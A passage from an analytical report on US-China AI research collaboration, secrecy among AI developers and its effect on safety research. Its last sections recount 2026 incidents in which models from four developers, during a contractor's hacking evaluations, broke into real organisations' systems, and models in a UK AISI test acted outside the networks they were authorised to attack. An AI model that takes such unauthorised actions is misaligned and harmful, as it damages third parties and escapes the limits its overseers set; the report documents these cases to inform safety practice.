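where C is their joint output and R_A and R_B are their totals. In the later year this gives 15 / √(100 × 400), or 7.5%. From the same papers, one analyst could report that collaboration had grown by half, and another that it had fallen by more than 60%.

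The real figures for AI have followed this pattern. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) covers 496,577 AI papers from 1990 to 2021. Over that period, American researchers became more likely to work with Chinese colleagues, while China's rate of collaboration with the United States fell slightly after 2017. Most of the conferences in the study came from the China Computer Federation's list of recommended venues, so the federation's threat to remove NeurIPS from the list could also have affected what later studies count as AI research.

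China's research output has kept growing. The Association for Computing Machinery, a publisher based in New York, told The Wire China that authors in China led 40% of the 40,000 articles it published in 2025, double the figure for 2020. Joint work would have had to grow just as fast to keep its share.

Scientific American describes an analysis by Springer Nature's team in China of papers from all fields of science between 2013 and 2023. The share of China's papers with a foreign co-author peaked at 26.6% in 2018, or roughly 110,000 papers. By 2023 the share had fallen by 7.2 percentage points, if that is what the article's "7.2%" means, but China's total output had nearly doubled to 759,000 papers. That implies about 147,000 papers with foreign co-authors in 2023, a third more than in 2018, although the number had dipped in 2022. The share with an American co-author fell by 6.4 points between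 2017 and 2023, more than for any other country, and this accounts for most of the decline in the foreign share.

ASPI finds a steeper fall in a narrower set of fields. In its data, more than 7 million papers on 74 technologies it considers critical, joint American and Chinese output peaked in 2019. This measure depends less on the number of papers than the Springer Nature analysis does, because ASPI gives a joint paper less weight if it also has authors from other countries. A move towards larger international teams would therefore lower the total even if the two countries wrote just as many papers together. Adjusted for the growth of research, collaboration is falling back towards its 2005 level.

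ASPI also reports that American scientists took part in nearly half of China's international collaborations in 2016 and now take part in slightly more than a quarter. This share can fall even if the United States and China collaborate as much as before, because China has been working more with other countries, such as Pakistan and Saudi Arabia.

ASPI attributes the decline partly to government policy, because the decline began soon after the United States introduced measures such as the China Initiative. The pandemic also began soon afterwards, and Scientific American quotes Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney as saying that the pandemic worsened a decline already under way. Funding alone doesn't seem to determine how much researchers collaborate. Spending by Britain's national research agency on joint projects with China fell from £112 million in 2016 to £400,000 in 2022,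 yet British collaboration with China levelled off rather than clearly falling.

### Joint papers on AI and AI safety

Joint research on AI at first held up better than joint research in other sciences. American and Chinese researchers published about 3% more joint AI papers in 2021 than the year before, according to Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO). Across all fields, their joint papers fell by 5% that year, according to Japanese government analysts.

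Estimates of how many AI papers American and Chinese researchers have written together vary because databases include different publications and define AI differently, so their figures can't be combined into one trend. The National's *How US and China collaborate on AI despite rivalry* (2025) reports that ETO counted more than 46,000 over a decade. MERICS, a German research institute on China, cites another database with 64,325 between 2010 and 2021, almost three times as many as British and American researchers wrote together. Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, gives 9,660 for 2021 alone, five times as many as in 2010. The next edition of Stanford's annual AI Index put the increase over those years at only about fourfold.

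*Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (2026) finds that even in those years of growth, the two countries collaborated less than would be expected statistically, and that the gap grew from 2000 to 2021. Britain and Germany moved closer to the United States and away from China, while countries such as Japan, Canada and France developed closer ties with both.

The main evidence of a later decline in AI collaboration is a study in *Science and Public Policy* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), which analysed 1.4 million AI publications from 2000 to 2025. They call 2017 to 2021 a period of peak collaboration under geopolitical strain, and 2022 to 2025 one of "strategic bifurcation". Zhang told The Wire China that the American and Chinese partnership in AI peaked in 2019, and that separate clusters of collaborators are now forming around each country. Scientific American also quotes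 her on science as a whole, so the two articles are not fully independent support for her view.

*Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) also connects a fall in the international share of machine-learning papers between 2020 and 2024 with less joint work between China and the United States. It describes a significant contraction, but according to one figure it cites, from the AI Index, the number of joint papers still grew by 2.1% in 2021, the slowest growth since 2010.

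The magazine WIRED counted 134 joint US-Chinese papers among the 4,497 at NeurIPS in 2024, and 141 among the 5,290 in 2025. The number rose by 5%, but the share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. That drop could easily be chance, because the 2024 rate would have produced about 158 joint papers in 2025, only 17 more than WIRED found. The count contradicts the impression of Ren, the conference's communications chair in 2025, who told The Wire China that he saw "very few, if any" collaborations between the two countries. Both conferences took place before the dispute of 2026, so the count doesn't measure its effect on joint work.

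The evidence on AI safety research is thinner and older. According to Bucknall and colleagues, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American safety researchers, and it has kept that position. But their chart leaves out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so it misses most of the period that Zhang and colleagues call bifurcation. China could also remain the largest partner while its joint work with the United States declined, if other countries' joint work with the United States declined too or had always been much smaller. Most American safety papers have no foreign co-author.

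It is therefore unclear whether joint safety research has fallen since 2022. The figures for AI in general are a weak guide because they mostly count work with no direct connection to safety.

### What co-authorship misses

Researchers can learn from rivals without co-authoring papers with them. Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, in a paper at NeurIPS in 2017, and Chinese companies built on it. Delip Rao of the University of Pennsylvania told The Wire China that innovations from DeepSeek and from Alibaba's Qwen models had in turn changed practices in the industry.

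This kind of learning may have weakened too. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* measures knowledge exchange separately from collaboration and finds the same pattern. The two countries exchanged less knowledge than expected, and the gap widened up to 2021. The data end before Chinese companies released their most influential open models.

Open models allow research exchange that doesn't show up in counts of papers. An American researcher can download a Chinese model's weights, test its safeguards and publish the results without contacting the developer. Governments can still restrict some uses of these models. In October 2026 the American government gave notice that civilian federal agencies had to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and stop buying them, according to *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese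 state-owned newspaper. Microsoft had already offered DeepSeek's R1 model to its cloud customers. Learning from a rival's model can also cause disputes, as when American companies accuse Chinese companies of training models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation.

Co-authorship counts can also change when researchers move. If a researcher in Beijing writes papers with a colleague at Stanford and then takes a job there, their next paper will count as purely American, although the same two people wrote it. If one of them returns to China, their papers will count as international again. A database may also count a paper as international if its only author has posts in both countries. A study for *Nature*, cited by Scientific American, found over 20% fewer authors with dual American and Chinese affiliations in 2021 than in 2019. Some of the fall in joint papers may therefore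 have come from scientists giving up a second post, perhaps while still talking to the same colleagues.

Tacit knowledge is harder to replace if fewer people move between the two countries. KrASIA reports that American companies and institutions rely heavily on talent from China. Yet the public university professor who spoke to The Wire China said applicants from Tsinghua or Peking University had become very hard to find. His experience may not be typical, but the figures for joint papers do not count students who never arrive. Any loss would come years later, in the papers those students would have written with former classmates in China.

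## What happens to discovery when scientific exchange is cut?

A fall in joint papers doesn't necessarily mean fewer discoveries, because a researcher who loses a foreign colleague may find another or do equally good work at home. It is also hard to tell how much the colleague contributed, since strong researchers attract foreign partners more easily and would probably have written good papers anyway. The benefit of reading other scientists' work is hard to measure for a similar reason. Scientists who cite the latest leading research write more highly cited papers themselves, but Alessandro Iaria and his co-authors wrote on VoxEU that this may only show that leading scientists cite each other, as the founders of quantum physics did.

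To measure the effect of cutting scientific exchange, economists compare scientists who were cut off from foreign colleagues with similar scientists who were not. A well-studied recent case is the American crackdown on research ties with China in 2018. Researchers in each country who had partners in the other went on publishing nearly as many papers as before, but their papers received fewer citations. The drop was about 10% for American life scientists and about 6% for Chinese researchers in a wider range of fields.

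### American life scientists with partners in China

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) began investigating foreign funding with a letter to universities on 20 August 2018, and investigated only a few hundred people. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the investigations also affected the many scientists who had worked with Chinese colleagues but faced no accusations.

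Researchers identified 35,140 senior life scientists in the United States who had written at least one paper with someone at a Chinese institution between 2010 and 2014. They compared them with 78,086 who had foreign co-authors in that period but none in China up to 2018, following both groups' publications from 2015 to 2021.

This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected group over the same period. In this study, average citations fell in both groups because newer papers have had less time to collect them.

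| Average citations per scientist | 2015–2018 | 2019–2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had partners in China | 383.8 | 147.4 | −62% |
| Had foreign partners elsewhere only | 114.0 | 47.9 | −58% |

If the first group's citations had fallen at the same rate as the second group's, its later average would have been about 161. The actual average was 147, which is 9% lower. Jia and colleagues put the loss at 10.5% after adjusting for each scientist's earlier output and ethnicity (inferred from surnames). The number of papers in PubMed, the main database for medicine and biology, fell by only about 2%. A peer-reviewed version, *The impact of US-China tensions on US science*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2024.

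The method assumes that without the investigations, both groups' citations would have changed at the same rate, which is plausible because the groups were on similar paths before 2018. But the scientists with Chinese partners started with more than three times as many citations, so anything that hurt leading scientists in particular, as the pandemic may have, could look like an effect of the investigations. However, the gap had already opened in 2019, before the pandemic, and it was widest in fields where Americans and Chinese had worked together most. In a field where joint papers made up four percentage points more of the total, the loss was six points larger.

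If Chinese scientists cited American work less after 2018, their former American partners would lose citations even if the quality of the partners' research hadn't changed. But Jia and colleagues found similar losses when they weighted papers by the standing of the journals that published them, so a change in citing habits is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Lost NIH funding doesn't fully explain the decline either, because citations also fell for papers the NIH had not funded. Jia and colleagues interviewed 12 scientists, several of whom said they had become less willing to start projects with Chinese colleagues and had switched to other topics, which made them less productive. They also had fewer students and collaborators from China. The decline was similar at universities with and without publicly reported investigations, which suggests that the fear was widespread.

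In *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration*, Furnas, Jia and colleagues (2026) showed American policymakers and scientists research proposals that differed only in the location of a key collaborator. Both groups were less willing to support a proposal if the collaborator was in China rather than Germany, and more of their support was conditional. Asian scientists showed the same preference.

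### Chinese researchers with partners in the United States

*Scientific Isolation?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2025) studied the Chinese side of these partnerships. It compared 23,662 researchers in China who had relied heavily on American co-authors with 17,858 who had relied heavily on European ones. Neither group had co-authors from the other region. The study selected both groups from papers published between 2008 and 2012, then used the Scopus database to follow their work from 2013 to 2021. It refers to the event as the China Initiative, but its estimate covers all the American restrictions of 2018, including the NIH investigations.

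After 2018, researchers with American partners lost 3.9 citations a year relative to those with European partners, or about 6% of their earlier average of 63.6. They published about 2% fewer papers, and 9% fewer in the most-cited 5% of journals.

The abstract of an earlier draft, *Does Chinese Research Hinge on US Co-Authors?* (Aghion, Antonin and colleagues, 2024), gives a larger loss of citations, 13%. But the results table in that draft has the same estimate as the later one, a loss of 3.9 citations from an average of 63.6, and the accompanying text also gives 6%. The later draft therefore corrected the headline figure without changing the estimate. Neither draft explains the 13%, though it happens to match the loss among the most-cited third of researchers, who lost 15.9 citations a year from an average of 118.4.

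The citation result has a more serious weakness, because the two groups' citations were already changing at different rates before 2018, and chance would not easily explain the difference (p = 0.006). Some of the later gap might therefore have appeared without any crackdown. The same check found no such problem for papers in leading journals, so the 9% loss is better evidence than the 6% loss. Rerunning the analysis as if the restrictions had begun in 2010, when nothing comparable happened, showed no similar break.

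Chinese researchers who lost American collaborators were as likely as the comparison group to publish with someone new, but their co-authors had weaker records. The average co-author's h-index, the largest number h such that the person has h papers with at least h citations each, fell by about 0.4 from 14.9. Chinese researchers who had mainly relied on Americans as last authors, who in most laboratory sciences run the laboratory and provide the resources, published 23% fewer papers in leading journals. Those who had relied on Americans as middle authors saw little change.

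The effect on Chinese science as a whole is much less certain. The group studied lost about 355 papers a year in leading journals, or roughly 1% of China's total in 2017. To include researchers outside the group, Aghion and colleagues take the fall in the American share of the authorship of China's leading papers, five percentage points between 2017 and 2021, and multiply it by four, because the total loss in their study was four times the American share of the missing papers. This gives a loss of 20%. A similar calculation in the 2024 draft used a fall of 1.5% and gave a loss of about 6%.

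The larger estimate assumes that the restrictions caused the whole fall and that researchers who depended less on Americans suffered in the same proportion. Even so, the 2025 draft calls the aggregate effect "relatively modest" because China's output of leading papers kept growing.

### Students, reading and fear

The 2018 restrictions affected established researchers, but tension between the two countries also changed where people trained. *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024) used researchers' CVs from the website ORCID, including those of 129,223 people who began doctorates between 2008 and 2019. After 2016, ethnically Chinese students became 15% less likely to enter an American doctoral programme, and those who did enter one became 4% less likely to stay in the United States after graduating. Many chose other English-speaking countries.

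Scientists in China cited American research less, especially recent and leading work, while American scientists cited Chinese research as often as before. Yet researchers in China who had relied on American science published about as much as before. Aghion and colleagues compared them with Chinese authors who had cited British work.

In the United States, ethnically Chinese researchers became 8 to 11% less productive and 10% more likely to stop publishing. The first version of the study, from June 2024, put the productivity loss at no more than 6%, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on how it is measured.

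Flynn and colleagues attribute these changes mainly to perceived hostility. Many of the effects began around 2016, before the China Initiative, and they reached ethnically Chinese scientists from third countries and people with no professional ties to China. Enrolment also fell more at universities in Republican-leaning states. However, the researchers treat everything that soured relations from 2016 onwards, including election rhetoric and later policy, as a single event, so they can't isolate the effect of any one restriction. They also infer ethnicity from names. If hostility is the main cause, people may stay away long after a government lifts a restriction.

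### War and secrecy

The First World War separated scientists far more completely. Allied scientists lost touch with colleagues in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers in 1914, and an Allied boycott kept them apart until 1926. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from their own side. Both groups lived through the war, so its general effects on science should cancel out if it disrupted them equally.

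Citations to recent foreign research fell after 1914, and the titles of papers from the two camps became less alike. An early version of the study estimated that the boycott roughly doubled the citation penalty scientists imposed on work from enemy countries. Scientists who had relied on foreign research became less productive than the comparison group and introduced fewer new scientific words, including fewer that later appeared in patents. According to a summary by Iaria and colleagues, research worthy of a Nobel nomination fell sharply.

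Access to the best work mattered most. Productivity fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. The most prolific scientists had the largest absolute declines, as they did in China a century later. But war work may explain part of these declines. Governments assigned many scientists to weapons and supplies, and the fields they called on most, such as chemistry, may also have been the ones that had depended most on foreign research.

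Governments can also keep findings from their own citizens. During the Second World War, the US Patent Office issued secrecy orders on about 11,000 patent applications, in fields such as radar and synthetic materials. An order barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or applying for a patent abroad, and stopped the office from granting the patent. The government lifted nearly all the orders when the war ended. The economist Daniel Gross found that the secret inventions led to less follow-on invention, and that it came later. Firms that received orders also shifted their patenting to other technologies.

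Despite these harms, Gross found that the orders did keep sensitive technology out of public view. The comparison is imperfect because officials chose the inventions for their military importance, so interest in some of them might have fallen after 1945 even if the patents had always been public.

### Races to publish first

Competition can damage research even when nobody restricts exchange. The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this in structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The field is unusually well suited to such a test because biologists deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which records objective measures of its accuracy. The archive keeps a structure confidential until the team publishes, so two teams can race to solve the same protein without knowing each other's results.

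Hill and Stein estimated how much attention each protein was likely to attract. The most promising proteins drew more competitors, and teams solved their structures faster but less accurately. The pattern was weaker among scientists in large publicly funded consortia, whose jobs depended less on publishing first. This suggests that racing reduced accuracy, though important proteins might also be harder to solve. Other scientists may have to solve a rushed structure again before they can rely on it.

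In a related study, Hill and Stein found that teams that lost such a race received about a fifth fewer citations than the winners. Biologists surveyed expected a larger penalty. Scientists who overestimate what they would lose by coming second have more reason to rush and to say little about unfinished work. Telling them the true penalty might weaken that incentive, but it wouldn't remove it.

The result fits the theory of technology races, in which competitors give up safety to win. But an inaccurate protein structure rarely hurts anyone, and biologists can measure its accuracy. AI developers have no equally objective measure of whether a safety evaluation was thorough, so rushed work would be harder to detect.

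### How far do these findings apply to AI and cybersecurity?

None of these studies measures AI or cybersecurity separately. Aghion and colleagues included computer science among 16 fields, but found the clearest losses in fields such as materials science, energy, chemistry and pharmacology. Counting papers in leading journals also misses much of the important work in AI, which appears at conferences and as preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

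Preprints should protect AI researchers from some of what happened in 1914. A researcher in Beijing can read a Stanford paper the day it goes online, and often download the code as well. But medical researchers could still read each other's papers after 2018, and those with partners in the other country lost citations anyway. They had lost the chance to work together, including access to colleagues' tacit knowledge and equipment, which free access to papers does not replace.

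The wartime cases more closely resemble findings that never reach a preprint. If a company keeps a training method secret, outsiders are in much the same position as inventors who couldn't read a classified patent. They may spend months rediscovering the method, or build on a worse one. But they may also learn it in other ways, such as from an employee who changes jobs, which was less likely between countries at war.

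AI research moves quickly, which could make a break in exchange either more or less harmful. Outside the social sciences, peer review takes 22 weeks on average, according to a survey that Aghion and colleagues cite. An AI researcher can post a preprint without waiting for review, so work with a new partner could appear sooner. But methods also go out of date faster, so missing a year of joint work might put a researcher further behind.

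Dependence on computing power could increase the loss in AI. Chinese researchers who had relied on Americans who ran laboratories suffered most, and the equivalent in AI is a partner with a large supply of specialised chips. A university group that loses such a partner may be unable to run an experiment, even if it can still read published papers. This concern applies less to the largest models, which few universities in either country have enough computing power to work on.

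The expense of such research might also lead countries to collaborate. Particle physicists share accelerators that no single country could easily afford, and Ganguli and MacGarvie (2025) expect large-scale AI research to encourage bigger and more international teams in *Science Without Borders?*. In this respect, though, AI has so far been closer to the space race than to particle physics, because companies in the United States and China have built their own data centres and governments treat advanced chips as strategic goods.

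Researchers in China can probably find good replacements for lost partners more easily in AI than in many other fields. Aghion and colleagues found the largest losses in fields where American authors received most of the citations to leading papers. China's rise to first place at NeurIPS suggests that Chinese AI researchers now have many strong potential partners at home. The United States may be more vulnerable to a cut in exchange than it was in 2018, because it has more to learn from Chinese work and relies on Chinese students to staff its laboratories.

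Papers and citations are an even weaker guide to cybersecurity, where the most useful result may be a private warning that an attacker is exploiting a particular flaw. Such a warning may be worthless if it arrives a week late, while a medical paper may still be useful after a year's delay. Wartime patent secrecy is the closest of these cases, because officials withheld inventions that an enemy might have used. But that secrecy slowed invention, whereas withholding a warning can leave people open to an attack already under way.

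The studies also can't show how much safety research would suffer, because a 10% loss of citations doesn't mean a 10% loss of important safety findings. Researchers may have dropped only minor projects, or one of the missing papers may have contained a method that everyone needed.

### Evidence against a large cost

Some evidence suggests that scientists adapt well. In Aghion and colleagues' study, the least-cited third of Chinese researchers published about as many papers as the comparison group. A similar study by Li and Wang found a considerably smaller effect on Chinese researchers, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge.

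Their own conclusion also casts some doubt on the American losses, because they report there that American researchers who had worked with Chinese partners do not appear to have been affected. This conflicts with their discussion a page earlier, where they say that the policy harmed science in both countries, and with Jia and colleagues' result. Differences in the fields covered might explain part of the disagreement with Jia and colleagues, who studied only the life sciences, but the paper doesn't resolve it.

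In 2001 the United States restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells, and American output in the field at first fell well below what earlier trends suggested. The shortfall shrank after 2003, partly because American scientists worked with partners abroad. Researchers cut off from a rival country could similarly work with partners in third countries, unless those countries impose similar restrictions.

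A country may also gain by developing its own capacity. China has offered researchers abroad generous salaries and start-up funds to return. One study that Ganguli and MacGarvie review found that early-career scientists who accepted became more productive than similar scientists who stayed abroad, apparently because they had more funding and larger teams. Another found that their productivity fell at first, which cancelled out the later gain. Returning scientists also raised the output of colleagues at lower-ranked Chinese universities, though not at elite ones. If American hostility drives such scientists home, China gains part of what the United States loses, and the world may lose little.

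How productive scientists are after returning home depends on the conditions there. Ganguli and MacGarvie describe research on foreign scientists whose American scholarships required them to go home after their doctorates. Those who returned to rich countries were as productive as similar scientists who stayed, but those who returned to countries with middling incomes per person published 44% fewer papers. China's leading universities now have far more money and equipment than the country's average income would suggest, so a scientist who returns to one of them may lose very little.

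There is less evidence that isolation leads a country to do more fundamental research of its own. Aghion and colleagues found no increase in how many papers the affected Chinese researchers published in basic-science journals. These researchers may have become slightly less likely to publish any such paper in a given year. The study covers only the first three years after the restrictions, too short a time to build a new research programme.

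The studies of the 2018 restrictions can't show whether the policy was worthwhile overall, because none of them puts a value on its security benefit. Jia and colleagues cite work that found American institutions collaborating with Chinese ones linked to the military, some of them involved in mass surveillance. Stopping such projects might be worth a loss of citations.

The losses may also grow with time. Both studies of established researchers end in 2021, when many papers still came from projects begun before the crackdown. They also leave out the research that students who never came would have done. Chinese doctoral students in 161 American chemistry departments published 22 to 44% more than their American classmates, according to research that Ganguli and MacGarvie describe. These students were an unusually select group, and many of those who now go elsewhere will still do good research,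 but not in American laboratories.

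## Has secrecy among AI developers slowed safety research?

Economists could estimate the damage from the 2018 crackdown because the scientists it affected had a record of earlier papers. There is no such record of findings that AI companies never publish, but researchers can still count what companies disclose and sometimes work out when a company discovered a problem, whom it told and when the public learned of it. In one such case, in 2026, models from four developers got into outside organisations' systems during tests run by a single contractor. Nobody noticed for months, which delayed the response far more than secrecy did. But the search that exposed the fault began only because a competitor had published an account of its own incident.

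### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above 37 in 2023.

Much of the fall comes from changes to the index. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary of the results, gives these newcomers 32, 26, 14 and 14 points. Without them, the average would have been about 49. Companies were also less willing to report on themselves. Only 30% of those asked agreed to in 2025, compared with 74% the year before, when these reports revealed new information on about 17 questions per company.

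Some companies became more secretive. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power and energy it used to train its model, but withheld both figures in 2025. Meta's transparency score fell by 29 points and OpenAI's by 14, while Amazon's, Anthropic's and Google's fell by 6 or fewer.

The scores by topic are more useful for judging safety research. The table gives the percentage of available points that six large developers earned and the average for all 13.

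| Topic | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | DeepSeek | Alibaba | All 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Computing used | 0 | 0 | 11 | 22 | 44 | 11 | 26 |
| Risks | 60 | 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 32 |
| Safeguards in the model | 80 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 37 |
| Monitoring after release | 57 | 71 | 43 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 43 |

Anthropic and OpenAI scored zero on disclosing their training data and computing, information that would help a competitor build a similar model, but did well on disclosing risks and safeguards. DeepSeek shows nearly the opposite pattern. The two American companies therefore withhold mainly the research that is most useful to competitors.

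Outsiders can't easily check the safety information that companies do publish. No company released the code and prompts needed to repeat its tests of its safeguards, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model trained on a test may pass because it recognises the questions, so a good result is weak evidence of how it would behave in a new situation. Publishing a safety test, such as Anthropic's blackmail scenario, can make this problem worse, because the text may end up in the data on which other companies train their next models.

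The index covers only public disclosure, so a company gets no credit for privately warning a competitor. It records whether a developer had published its risk evaluations by the time it released a model, but not how long the developer had known the results.

Counts of papers have a similar limit, because they don't show what share of a company's safety research was published. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024, or between two and three a month for the three companies combined. If a company doubled its safety staff and went on publishing at the same rate, it would look just as open as before, although it was withholding more.

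Incidents may be the least visible category. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents in September 2026. Even if most were trivial, the companies have described very few incidents in enough detail for others to learn from.

### Competition and copying

Wan and colleagues suggest that companies say little about their computing because they regard it as a competitive advantage. The developers whose models are thought to have used the most computing disclose the least about it. Yet IBM earned every point on data and computing, so commercial pressure doesn't force a company to be secretive. IBM and the two companies ranked behind it probably have less to lose by being open, because they sell mainly to other businesses and aren't racing to build the most capable model.

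American developers also worry about competitors distilling their models. On 8 September 2026, three US government agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to do this. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, and that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware. China called the accusation "groundless".

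Withholding safety papers gives a developer little protection against distillation, because a company that distils a model trains its own model on the answers. But many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a competitor could train on that too, so developers have a motive to hide it. Hiding it can prevent safety researchers from checking it for signs that a model is deceiving its users. Anthropic couldn't read the reasoning when it tested OpenAI's models in 2025, even though OpenAI had agreed to the exercise. OpenAI may have withheld it for reasons other than preventing copying.

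The dispute also makes it harder to discuss safety separately from competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in an essay of 12 September, but he also proposed blocking chip sales to China and restricting unauthorised distillation. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that Beijing is likely to judge such a proposal by its effects on competition as well as its safety benefits.

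### Lawsuits and antitrust law

Lawsuits give companies another reason to withhold information about training data. Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025, and Wan and colleagues think continuing litigation discourages other developers from naming their sources.

Security incidents can also lead to legal trouble. *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (Pardesi and Dey, 2026) reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all potentially relevant documents. OpenAI said it would take the request seriously and publish a technical report. The legal threat evidently did not stop it from publishing, and may have given it a reason to give its own account. But if nobody has noticed a company's incident, announcing it might create a legal case that would otherwise never have arisen.

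Antitrust law applies to agreements between competitors, and the risk depends on what they agree to do. Felstead examines four possible concerns: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and sharing competitively sensitive information. If several developers agreed to stop work whenever a model passed a danger threshold, they would be restricting output, however good their reasons. Sharing a jailbreak or a test result is much less likely to raise antitrust problems, at least if regulators treat it the way they said in 2014 they would treat technical data about cyber threats.

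American regulators made the legal position less certain in 2024 by withdrawing their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines, issued in 2000, had acknowledged that such collaboration can benefit consumers. Also in 2024, Anthropic asked the government to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead suggests either official guidance or new legislation modelled on existing laws about joint research and information sharing.

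Both remedies would help companies that want to work together. They would do little about findings that companies choose not to publish, because companies can already publish their own test results without a competitor's agreement.

### One faulty test and four developers

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks by asking them to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. In some of these exercises in 2026, the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake, although Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had been told there was no internet access. Several models found real organisations' systems online and broke into them, in most cases apparently mistaking them for part of the exercise.

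Most of the known dates come from Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, which had happened in a different test and involved a previously unknown software flaw. Anthropic began searching its own records two days later. It checked 141,006 test runs, and by 24 July it had found three incidents, the earliest from April. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations affected. It reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

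OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that Irregular had warned it on 29 July about a similar incident involving OpenAI's models. Meta disclosed its own incident the next day. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* reports that Meta had also learned of it from Irregular. Google's Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* reports that Irregular confirmed the same day that all four developers' incidents were part of one issue, and that it had told the developers in late July.

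| Developer | Incidents | Developer learned | Public learned | Delay in publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July, from its own search | 30 July | 6 days |
| OpenAI | Not dated in its statement | 29 July, from Irregular | 4 August | 6 days |
| Meta | Not dated in its statement | Late July, from Irregular | 5 August | 5 to 9 days |
| Google | May | Late July, from Irregular | 18 September | About 7 weeks |

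The delays for Meta and Google are estimates. They assume that Irregular could not have warned anyone before 27 July, because Anthropic says that neither it nor Irregular knew of the fault until Anthropic's search. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents to May, which fits Google's account but not Anthropic's earliest cases.

Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to disclose Gemini's intrusions publicly because they had done no harm. Google had told the three organisations about them, and it said that Gemini had stopped each time.

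When a reporter asked on 7 August whether any clients besides Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had been affected, Irregular also would not go into detail while its investigation continued (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Irregular later said it had informed Google at least a week before the reporter asked.

A contractor that works for several rivals may be the only party able to see that they have the same problem. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each describe an exercise in which the fictional target happened to share its name with a real organisation. Their accounts don't establish whether all three used the same exercise. If they did, models from three companies may have attacked the same organisation, and each developer would have known about only its own part.

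### Could an earlier warning have prevented an incident?

The fault already existed in April, and if Anthropic or Irregular had noticed it then, Irregular could have corrected the test machines before Gemini used them in May. But if neither company knew about the fault, neither was withholding a warning. Anthropic's first incident went unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, but the company published its findings only six days after it had them. Anthropic says that checking the internet connections beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

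Secrecy may also have delayed the discovery of incidents by leaving companies with no reason to search their records. Anthropic had the records of its April incident all along, and found the problem within three days of reading about OpenAI's. OpenAI later revealed that its agents had also broken into RubyGems, a service that distributes software, in May. If OpenAI had known and announced this at the time, its competitors might have searched their records two months sooner. But Engadget gives no date for OpenAI's discovery of the RubyGems incident, so this could be another case of late detection rather than secrecy.

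Even an early public warning might not have been enough. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) began a test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's announcement about Hugging Face. It deliberately gave the models internet access so they could fetch tools as a human attacker would. Models from OpenAI and another developer then took actions outside the simulated networks they had permission to attack. According to OpenAI, AISI noticed on 28 July and contained the activity within about an hour. OpenAI counts 19 events, two of them involving its own model. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5 acted without authorisation in AISI's testing.

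AISI told the models which networks they could attack and named several systems that were off limits, but it did not say what they could do on the open internet. AISI thinks this omission may have contributed to the incident. Anthropic had drawn a similar lesson from its own cases, writing that Claude would probably not have gone online if the instructions had stated clearly which systems were part of the exercise. But Anthropic published this finding on 30 July, five days after AISI's test began.

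In the known timeline, this comes closest to a case of a useful warning arriving too late. But Anthropic had identified its incidents only the day before AISI started, so even an immediate private call would have left AISI almost no time to rewrite its instructions. AISI could also have read OpenAI's announcement, which should have made any tester more careful about internet access.

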